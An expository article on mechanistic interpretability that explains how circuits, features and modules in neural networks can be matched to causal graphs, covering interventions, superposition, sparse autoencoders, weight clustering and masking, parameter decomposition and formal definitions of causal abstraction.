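# Matching circuits and modules in neural networks to causal graphs

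## Neural networks, circuits and causal graphs

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside neural networks to explain how the networks produce their outputs. They often present their findings as a diagram with a handful of boxes and arrows, although the network itself has millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For example, a researcher might report that part of a network adds two digits, carries the one and outputs the sum, or that it finds the names in a sentence, drops the repeated one and outputs the name left over. To judge such a diagram, researchers need to know what would make it an accurate description of the network and which experiments could show that it is.

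### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. The input, an image or a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by fixed weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each total (a common choice turns negative totals into zero). The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and a single position in the list is a neuron. In a language model, the last layer gives a score for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. People therefore design how a model learns but do not choose what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so the trained network has to be reverse-engineered.

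Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token of the text, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the parts that do the processing communicate through it. Those parts are of two kinds. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that a head working at the end of a sentence can copy something from the stream of an earlier word. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary network) transform the numbers at each token separately. Both "read" from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and both "write" to it by adding their result. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

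$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original input and everything that earlier heads and MLP layers have written. This matters for drawing graphs because a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote, even if no part in between was involved.

### Graphs, causal models and interventions

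A neural network's computational graph is a diagram of its calculation, with one node for each computed quantity and an arrow from each quantity to those that depend directly on it. Within a single pass, the calculation runs from input to output without returning to an earlier step, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself.

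The same network can be drawn as a graph at different levels of detail. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists several that are in use, from whole attention heads and MLP layers down to individual neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. A node may also be a feature (a quantity the network represents, often spread over many neurons) or a module (a group of parts that work together). A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph (some of its nodes and arrows) that a researcher believes produces a particular behaviour.

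A structural causal model is a set of variables in which each variable, apart from the inputs, has a rule that computes its value from its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Take three variables:

- $X$ is the input.
- $M = 2X$.
- $Y = X + M$.

The arrows run from $X$ to $M$, from $X$ to $Y$ and from $M$ to $Y$. If $X$ is 3, then $M$ is 6 and $Y$ is 9. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally sets it. Variables downstream still follow their own rules. If $X$ stays at 3 and an intervention sets $M$ to 10, written $do(M=10)$, then $Y$ becomes 13.

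Suppose someone can watch this model run but cannot see its rules. In every run $Y$ equals both $3X$ and $1.5M$, so observation cannot show whether $Y$ depends on $X$ alone, on $M$ alone or on both. The intervention can show this, because with $X$ at 3 and $M$ forced to 10, a rule that used only $X$ would give 9, a rule that used only $M$ would give 15, and the true rule gives 13. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face the same problem with far more variables, which is why so much of their evidence comes from interventions.

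### Where circuit research came from

The modern use of "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* describes circuits as sets of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, curve detectors take their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the strong positive weights between the two lie along the shape of the curve. In another, two mirrored pathways detect dogs' heads facing left and right. These pathways inhibit each other before they feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Much of the evidence came from reading weights. For the curve detectors, the team also set all the weights by hand according to their account of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

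Olah and colleagues called their general claims speculative, but they also proposed a test that could falsify claims about circuits. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Elhage and colleagues then extended this work to language models, starting with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs.

Explicitly causal methods developed alongside this work. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces them to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force individual neurons on or off, and to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues that scored neurons and attention heads by their causal effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes writing down a candidate algorithm, a small causal model that a person can read, and then checking that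 parts of the network respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do. Its example is a network that adds three numbers. The candidate algorithm adds $x$ and $y$, then adds $z$ to that sum, so it outputs 6 for the input 1, 2, 3. If the intermediate sum is replaced with 9, its value for the input 4, 5, 6, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network stores $x+y$ at some location, then copying the activations there from the 4, 5, 6 run into the 1, 2, 3 run should make the network output 12 as well.

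*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, a small but real language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and on sentences of this type it ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The proposed algorithm identifies the names, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name is repeated, others steer attention away from it, and "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name to the output. To ensure "structural correspondence" between circuit and model, the paper requires that the circuit do the task as well as the whole model, include every node the model uses for the task, and include no nodes it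 doesn't use. The circuit did better than a simpler alternative but failed the hardest of these tests.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that anyone who writes that a circuit computes a function, or that a head mediates a behaviour, is making a causal claim and should state the assumptions behind it. Few papers seem to do this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited 30 papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. A smaller audit, of ten papers that Lin and Liu chose deliberately, searched the main text and also found no dedicated section, although six of the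 ten discussed their assumptions in part. Five offered a good score on some validation measure as support for a causal claim without stating what would make the score evidence of a cause.

### Three claims in one sentence

"This circuit implements that algorithm" can express three claims of very different strength:

1. The network is a causal graph.
2. Part of the network has the same structure as a small, readable causal graph.
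3. That small graph is the only correct one.

A neural network is a causal graph by construction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) map the network's inputs to variables set from outside, its activations and outputs to computed variables, and overwriting an activation to an intervention in the textbook sense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this view as standard in the field, and in the published version of their survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write that the computation graph is the full causal graph "by definition". The claim is equally true of an untrained network with random weights, so it cannot be a discovery about any particular network. It also does not imply that the network has learned anything about causes in the world, and McGrath and colleagues explicitly say they do not draw that inference.

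Someone who studies a neural network knows exactly how each variable is computed and can set any of them at will, whereas an economist has to guess at the causal graph and can rarely intervene. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that all the low-level causal facts about a network are, in an obvious sense, already known, but that a list of weights and activations still leaves people without an understanding of what the network does.

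A match between part of the network and a small, readable graph would supply that understanding. Here, the claim that the two match is empirical and can be false. Mueller and colleagues regard mapping the components of the full graph to the nodes of a small one as the main challenge of the field. Researchers must decide which components to keep, how to group them and which arrows to draw. The experiments then test the mapping and the small graph together.

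Joshi and colleagues note that if switching off a circuit changes a behaviour, the experiment shows the effect of that particular change, but further evidence is needed to show that the behaviour resides only in that circuit. Rival causal models are also easy to construct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any black box is trivially a causal model with one hidden variable, whose rule is the entire box.

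### What "the same structure" means

The strictest reading of "the same structure" is isomorphism, a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves all the relations between their parts. Three tiny graphs show the idea:

- $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$
- $R \rightarrow P \rightarrow Q$
- $K \leftarrow J \rightarrow L$

The graphs on $A, B, C$ and $R, P, Q$ are isomorphic. Pairing $A$ with $R$, $B$ with $P$ and $C$ with $Q$ maps every arrow in one graph to an arrow in the other, with none left over. The graph on $J, K, L$ also has three nodes and two arrows, but it isn't isomorphic to either chain, because two arrows leave $J$ and each node in a chain has at most one arrow leaving it.

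Two causal models are isomorphic only if their values and rules match as well as their arrows, so that each intervention on one has a counterpart on the other with the corresponding result. Suppose $B$ is twice $A$ in one chain, and $P$ is the square of $R$ in another. The arrows match, but an input of 3 gives 6 in the first chain and 9 in the second.

A trained network and a readable algorithm will almost never meet this standard, since a one-to-one match requires equal numbers of nodes. The name-completion circuit has 26 heads and its algorithm has three steps, so at least one step must correspond to several heads. The 26 heads are also not the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in all their main experiments, and when they switched off every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Researchers therefore usually settle for causal abstraction.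 This looser relation is usually many-to-one, and it requires the small model to give the same results as the large one under corresponding interventions.

### Why the answer matters

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. A correct causal graph should help with both, because it should hold for untried inputs and allow an engineer to predict the effects of an edit.

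The causal graph that first comes to mind can predict every output of a network correctly and still misdescribe how the network computes it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. People might do such sums with carries, but the transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Both methods give correct sums, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them, but an engineer who wanted to change the carry step would not find one in the network.

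Edits can also show that an accurate graph is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, other heads that do not normally do this job took over. Someone relying on a graph of only the usual route would have expected a much larger drop in performance. Barez and colleagues add that locating a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee reliable control, since an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

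Mueller and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which a language model refuses a request. The model may refuse because it represents the request as toxic, or because the text mentions a particular demographic group and such mentions often accompany toxic requests in the data. The causal graphs for these two explanations predict the same refusals on most test prompts, but their predictions differ for a harmless question that mentions the group and for a toxic request that does not.

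## What can serve as a node: neurons, features and modules

The variables of a causal graph can be whole layers, single neurons, weighted mixtures of neurons or sets of weights. The choice matters because the same network can look densely connected in one set of variables and like two separate chains in another. According to Mueller and colleagues, the nodes should make up a small part of the network, account for many inputs, explain only the behaviour of interest and stay true to what the network does. In practice, improving one of these usually worsens another.

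### Layers, heads and neurons

The coarsest choice of node is a whole layer. The resulting graph is a chain from the first layer to the last, which is correct but almost uninformative. All the information in a transformer passes through the residual stream at every depth, so replacing the entire stream at layer 5 with its value on another input makes the model give the output for that other input, whatever the model has learned.

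Attention heads and neurons are also defined by the architecture, so researchers can list them and switch them off one at a time. For the experiments in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 24 heads and 12,288 MLP neurons. It is feasible to test each of these separately but not to test every possible group, because $n$ neurons form $2^n - 1$ groups.

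The main difficulty is that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A graph that labels this neuron "animal name" is wrong for much of the text the model processes, and intervening on the neuron also disturbs whatever the model does with capitals and digits. Attention heads have the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues add that some representations seem to be spread over several heads or even layers, so no single head or layer is the right node for them.

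### Directions and superposition

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that the network uses them to store two quantities, $a$ and $b$, in the form

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b.$$

Suppose two neurons have activations $n_1 = a + b$ and $n_2 = a - b$. Both are polysemantic, because each responds to both $a$ and $b$. Any later part of the network that uses only $a$ must take input from both neurons, so a graph with neurons as nodes has arrows from each of them to everything downstream. An experimenter who wants to change $a$ without changing $b$ must also change both neurons. The weighted sums $(n_1+n_2)/2 = a$ and $(n_1-n_2)/2 = b$ give one node for each variable. Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in activation space, and several directions together span a subspace.

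Activation space has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a training procedure to find the useful ones. One option is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled concept from the activations. Probes often detect information that the network never uses, so a probe's direction becomes a credible node only after an intervention shows that it affects the output. Mueller and colleagues also warn that a trained component can learn a concept that was not in the network.

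Changing the axes is enough if there are no more features than neurons, but according to the superposition hypothesis, there are often more. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that usually only a few are active at a time. For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, projecting the activations onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are both active with strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength.

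Superposition also complicates the causal graph. The graph would have three variables where the layer has only two numbers, so nobody can set all three independently. Raising the first feature by 1 lowers the projections onto the other two by 0.5 each.

### Are features linear?

The idea that features are directions is the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues give it two core claims: a network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a concept by the scale of its vector. An earlier version also required every feature to be one-dimensional, but counterexamples have refuted this. (A network could place the twelve months around a circle, for instance, which takes two dimensions.)

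The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis says that models represent some concepts as directions, and the strong form extends this to all concepts. The weak form has good support, since linear probes work and researchers can steer models by adding vectors to their activations. The strong form is false for at least some models. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Róbert Csordás and others, who found features stored in the length of a vector, whatever its direction. No direction can serve as the node for such a feature, because the value along a direction is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Any such sum gives opposite values for $h$ and $-h$, even though the two vectors have the same length.

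Mueller and colleagues also report that nonlinear probes extract many concepts more easily than linear ones. This is weaker evidence, because a flexible probe can do part of the computation itself. Researchers could use nonlinear alignment maps to turn such features into nodes, but these maps can also do part of the computation.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of nodes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as a combination of many directions, of which only a few are active at once. In a common form, it computes

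$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and penalises large totals of $z$, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a "latent", and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction in the network. Since $z$ can be much longer than $h$, the method can find more features than the layer has dimensions. It also needs no labels, so researchers don't have to guess the concepts in advance. In the resulting graph, the nodes are latents, most of them inactive on any given input, and researchers have built circuits from them.

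However, the reconstruction is imperfect. When researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In GPT-2 small, such reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the autoencoder's training data matched the task and by 40% when it was general text. Researchers can add an "error node" for the difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. The reconstruction and the error node then add up to $h$, but the graph contains a cause that nobody can interpret.

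The nodes also depend on choices that have little to do with the network. In a larger dictionary of latents, a latent for cats may split into separate ones for Siamese, Persian and other breeds. A latent for "begins with e" may fail to respond to "elephant" because an elephant latent already covers that word. Training data matters too. Sharkey and colleagues describe autoencoders that had a good latent for refusing harmful requests when trained on chats, but not when trained on general text. They also point out that latents describe a mechanism's input and output activations, while the mechanism itself is in the weights.

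### Finding modules by clustering the weights

When a node stands for a group of parts, calling the group a "module" suggests both that the parts connect mainly to each other and that they do one job together, but these are different properties.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured only the connections. They turned each network into an undirected graph with a vertex for every neuron, and gave the edge between two neurons the absolute value of the weight between them. They then used spectral clustering, a standard way to partition a graph, to divide the neurons into 12 groups $X_1, \ldots, X_{12}$ with a low normalised cut:

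$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave a group, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the edge weights at each of its neurons, so edges inside the group count twice. If two groups each have a total edge weight of 9 inside them and 2 between them, each contributes 2/20 and the n-cut is 0.2. If the weight is 1 inside each group and 18 between them, each contributes 18/20 and the n-cut is 1.8.

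Uneven weights can lower the n-cut even when they are arranged randomly. Filan and colleagues therefore compared trained networks with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large image classifiers trained on the ImageNet dataset were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Medium-sized networks were typically no more clusterable than their copies, unless training included both dropout (switching off random neurons) and pruning (deleting most of the weights).

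The team also trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. Some networks had to add two different digits, which favours processing each half separately, while others saw two examples of the same digit. The adding networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower. This modestly supports the idea that clusters come from separate computations.

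The clustering ignores the direction and sign of each connection and uses no data, so it cannot show what a cluster does. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided such clusters by layer, deleted the pieces one at a time and compared the damage with that from deleting random groups of the same size. More pieces were unusually damaging than chance predicts, but the average piece was often no more damaging than a random group. Deleting a piece rarely hurt one class of image in particular. Clusters based on weights scored about as well as those based on correlated activations, though the two methods may have grouped different neurons.

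### Finding modules by masking the weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that clustering neurons can miss modules altogether. They compare neurons to wires, which two computations can share even if they use different weights. Their own method starts from a function, such as addition, and looks for the weights responsible:

1. Train the network on the full task and freeze its weights.
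2. Train a mask that keeps or removes each weight, using only examples of the chosen function and penalising every weight kept.
3. Treat the surviving weights as the module.
4. Invert the mask to remove the module, and check that the network fails at this function but still performs the others.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned addition separately for each sum, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. After the researchers removed the weights for the first sum, a simple feedforward network scored 20% on that sum and 94% on the other, and a recurrent network scored 2% and 100%. An accurate causal graph of these networks therefore needs two addition nodes rather than one.

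In another experiment, addition and multiplication shared their inputs and outputs. The networks used partly separate weights for the two operations, mostly in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were similar.

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used masks to look for the steps within a single task. Its image networks were given four pictures, each of two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape was both inside the other and touching it. A network could solve this with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or with a single template for the combination. If it has separate detectors, a subnetwork for "inside" should do well when the odd picture breaks only the "inside"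 rule and badly when it breaks only the "touching" rule, and deleting that subnetwork should reverse the pattern.

Image classifiers broadly showed this pattern, as did a small language model on a similar task with sentences. But in a task that combined touching with the number of shapes, "touching" was in a small subnetwork, while "number" was spread more widely. In three of the comparisons, including the one for "number", the results did not differ significantly from those of a network with random weights. Such controls are necessary because the search for a mask can itself supply the function, by finding a subnetwork that performs well even in an untrained network.

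### Whether structure and function coincide

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compared structural and functional modules in networks whose structure they controlled. Each network had two densely connected blocks of 100 neurons, with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them. Each block received one handwritten digit, and the network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The blocks could specialise, since each needed to tell the other only whether its digit was odd or even. For these networks, a standard measure of structural modularity is

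$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for complete separation.

On two of the three measures of specialisation, the blocks began to specialise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. On the third, which used masks, specialisation stayed low until $Q$ reached about 0.4. A network with $Q = 0.35$, or about 18% of the cross-connections, could look clearly modular on a wiring diagram and have almost no division of labour. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), the later version of the study, adds that the blocks specialised only when features of their environment were meaningfully separable, and did so more readily when resources were scarce.

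The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. For each network, they looked for two sets of variables such that deleting either set would ruin one task and spare the other. As variables, they tried individual neurons, then rotated axes, then axes from a more general linear map. Higher scores mean cleaner separation, and the two columns are for networks with different nonlinear functions.

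| Variables | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks have separable modules, but the modules share neurons, so dividing the neurons into groups does not separate the modules. We would expect a more flexible search to find better axes, but Saha and colleagues scored the axes by deletion on held-out data. Their evidence for vision and language models is less direct, because there they mainly checked whether each subspace grouped items with the same content or style, or the same meaning or syntax.

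Modules found from weights therefore match modules found from function only loosely. Weights can suggest candidate groups, but only a functional test can show that a group qualifies as a node.

### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition, which dates from 2025, uses weights and function together. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical by using simpler pieces. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of pieces, each built from two vectors, plus a small remainder $\Delta$:

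$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Wh = \sum_c U_c\,(V_c \cdot h) + \Delta h.$$

A piece multiplies $U_c$ by $V_c \cdot h$, which measures how far the activations $h$ point along $V_c$, and adds the result to the output. If $V_c \cdot h$ is zero, the piece adds nothing on this input.

A matrix can be split in endlessly many ways, just as 10 is 3 + 7 and also 4 + 6. Training selects a split by four requirements, which *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) sets out:

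- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input activates as few pieces as possible.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.
- Removing any combination of inactive pieces leaves the output unchanged.

The last requirement is the strictest. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unused pieces together would pass. Removing either one alone changes the output by 5, which shows that both matter.

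Bushnaq and colleagues applied a version of this method to their 67-million-parameter language model. During training, they searched for the most harmful combinations of removals and penalised the damage. The resulting decomposition used 9,972 pieces, with an average of 205 active at each token. A graph built from these pieces therefore has different active nodes for different inputs. In the attention layers, pieces typically spanned several heads, which is further evidence that a head is not a natural unit.

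With every piece switched on, the model's prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When the team kept only the pieces marked as necessary, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after about a tenth of its training. A 20-step search for harmful removals changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and a 160-step search changed them by 25.3. The pieces therefore meet the fourth requirement only against weak searches, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable either. The pieces balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a layer does to its input, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

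*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a rival method for splitting networks, which looks for directions in the parameters by reconstructing gradients. These measure how small changes to the weights would affect the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) links each piece of the weights to the activation features it takes in and produces, and extends the approach to Qwen-3-8B, a model with billions of parameters. The resulting graph has two kinds of node, with features as the quantities and pieces of weight as the operations on them.

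### How grouping can create a cycle

Merging nodes makes a graph smaller, but it can also stop the graph from being a DAG. Take the chain $A_1 \rightarrow B \rightarrow A_2$ with these rules:

- $A_1$ equals the input.
- $B = 2A_1$.
- $A_2 = B + 1$.

If the input is 3, then $A_1$ is 3, $B$ is 6 and $A_2$ is 7. Suppose a researcher merges $A_1$ and $A_2$ into a single node $A$ because they seem to do similar work. The merged graph has an arrow from $A$ to $B$ and another from $B$ back to $A$. It no longer gives an order of calculation, since each node's value depends on the other's. Interventions also become ambiguous. Forcing $B$ to 10 changes $A_2$ to 11 but leaves $A_1$ at 3, because $A$ contains both a cause and an effect of $B$.

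The residual stream makes it easy to create a cycle by accident when grouping heads into one node, because a head can affect a later one both directly and through parts in between. Grouping two such heads creates a cycle between their node and any outside part that uses the first head's output and feeds into the second. Filan and colleagues' clusters can span layers, and their graph is undirected, so the clustering cannot detect these cycles.

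Merging a single group of nodes creates no cycle if no path leaves the group and returns to it. When merging several groups, checking each one separately is not enough. For example, if $A_1$ feeds $B_1$ and $B_2$ feeds $A_2$, with no other arrows, then merging only the two $A$s or only the two $B$s creates no cycle, but merging both pairs does.

One remedy is to split every group by layer. In a feedforward network, neurons in the same layer do not feed into each other, so no cycle can form, but a module spanning four layers becomes four nodes. Hod and colleagues also split groups by layer, but they did so because layers at different depths tend to develop different representations. Another remedy is to absorb $B$ into the group, but then $B$ can't be studied separately.

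One can also keep the cycle and reason about it. *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025), from general research on causal inference, shows that a cyclic graph of groups can come from an acyclic graph of individual variables as long as no cycle runs entirely through groups with one member. The cycle between $A$ and $B$ meets this condition because $A$ has two members, but the merged graph doesn't show which of them comes before $B$. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) develops rules for reasoning about interventions under any grouping.

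## Isomorphism and abstraction between causal models

After choosing the nodes, a researcher still has to define what it means for a network to implement a candidate algorithm. There are several definitions, which differ mainly in how much detail the algorithm may leave out. Two tiny networks show why the choice matters. Each takes three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum.

- Network A has hidden units $a = x$, $b = y$ and $c = z$, and outputs $a + b + c$.
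- Network B has hidden units $p = x + y$ and $q = z$, and outputs $p + q$.

The two candidate algorithms take their names from the order in which they would add Network A's hidden units.

- $(a+b)+c$ computes $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$.
- $a+(b+c)$ computes $T = y + z$ and then outputs $x + T$.

The networks and the algorithms all give the same output for every input, so any reason to match a network with one algorithm and not the other must come from their internal computations.

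### Isomorphism and changes of coordinates

Neither algorithm is isomorphic to either network, because both networks have more hidden variables. For Network B this depends on a trivial detail, since $(a+b)+c$ would be isomorphic to that network if it had one more variable that held a copy of $z$. The two algorithms are isomorphic to each other, because pairing $x$ with $y$, $y$ with $z$, $z$ with $x$ and $S$ with $T$ matches every arrow and every rule. To tell them apart, we must also require that each input be paired with itself.

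A bijective translation is a little looser than an isomorphism. As Geiger and colleagues define it in *Causal Abstraction*, it rewrites a model in new variables without losing information, so every complete state of the old model corresponds to exactly one state of the new one. If $F$ stands for the old rules and $\tau$ translates old states into new ones, the new rules are

$$F^{*} = \tau \circ F \circ \tau^{-1}.$$

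In words: translate the state back into the old variables, apply the old rules, and translate the result forward again.

Their example is a model that outputs 1 if its inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Its two hidden variables hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$Y_1 = X_1\cos 20^\circ + X_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad Y_2 = -X_1 \sin 20^\circ + X_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

When both inputs are 1, $Y_1$ is about 1.28 and $Y_2$ about 0.60. The output rule undoes the rotation and checks whether the total is 2. Both inputs feed both hidden variables, and both hidden variables feed the output, so the graph has six arrows. Rotating the hidden variables back by 20 degrees gives new ones equal to $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each new variable depends on only one input, so the new graph has four arrows. The two graphs are therefore not isomorphic, even though the rotation loses no information.

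Interventions also look different in the two sets of variables. Suppose both inputs are 1 and someone sets the first new variable to 0. In the old variables, $Y_1$ moves from 1.28 to 0.34 and $Y_2$ from 0.60 to 0.94. If $X_2$ had been 0, both would have moved to 0. Setting $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to fixed values can't reproduce this effect on every input, because the operation must preserve whatever $X_2$ contributes. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow "interventionals", which replace a rule with a new one that may depend on the old one.

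Only some sets of such operations behave like sets of interventions. Ordinary interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and when two target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier. Operations that set one decimal digit of a number meet both conditions, as if each digit were its own variable. For example, setting the tens digit of 472 to 0 gives 402. An operation that flips a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second condition, because a second flip restores the original rule, whereas repeating an ordinary intervention changes nothing.

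Geiger and colleagues require a set of operations to be isomorphic to the ordinary interventions on some list of variables, meaning that the operations combine in the same way as those interventions. The isomorphism is between sets of interventions, not between the arrows of two graphs.

### Exact transformation

No bijective translation turns Network A into $(a+b)+c$, because many different states of the network share one value of $S$. Exact transformation permits this loss of detail. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. For a detailed model $L$ and a simple model $H$, it uses two maps:

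- $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$.
- $\omega$ translates allowed interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$.

Write $\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)$ for the values that all the variables of $L$ take after intervention $i$. Then $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$ if, for every allowed $i$,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

The left side of the equation is the result of intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the simple model. The two results must be equal, meaning that translating and intervening commute. Rubenstein and colleagues compare probability distributions over outcomes. The equation here is the version without probabilities that Geiger and colleagues use for neural networks.

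For Network A and $(a+b)+c$, let $\tau$ set $S$ to $a+b$ and leave the inputs and output unchanged. On the inputs 1, 2, 3, forcing $a$ to 4 and $b$ to 5 makes the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and $\tau$ maps the resulting state to $S = 9$ with output 12. Translating the intervention first gives "set $S$ to 9", and the algorithm then also outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

The map $\omega$ must meet two conditions. Every allowed intervention on $H$ must be the translation of at least one on $L$, so that someone could carry it out. The map must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does and more, their translations must stand in the same relation. Rubenstein and colleagues show why order matters using a low-level model in which two causes always cancel, so that their sum is 0 unless someone intervenes. They pair it with a simple high-level model in which the sum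 varies at random. All the probabilities agree if $\omega$ translates "do nothing" as "force the sum to 0" and translates "force the second cause to 0" as "do nothing". However, the low-level system without any intervention then corresponds to the high-level model with one.

Exactness also depends on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their examples would stop being exact if more interventions were allowed.

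### How unrelated models can pass

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that this definition is too easy to satisfy. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and only one setting of the background conditions ever occurs, then any two models are exact transformations of each other, because $\tau$ can send every state of one model to the single state that the other model takes.

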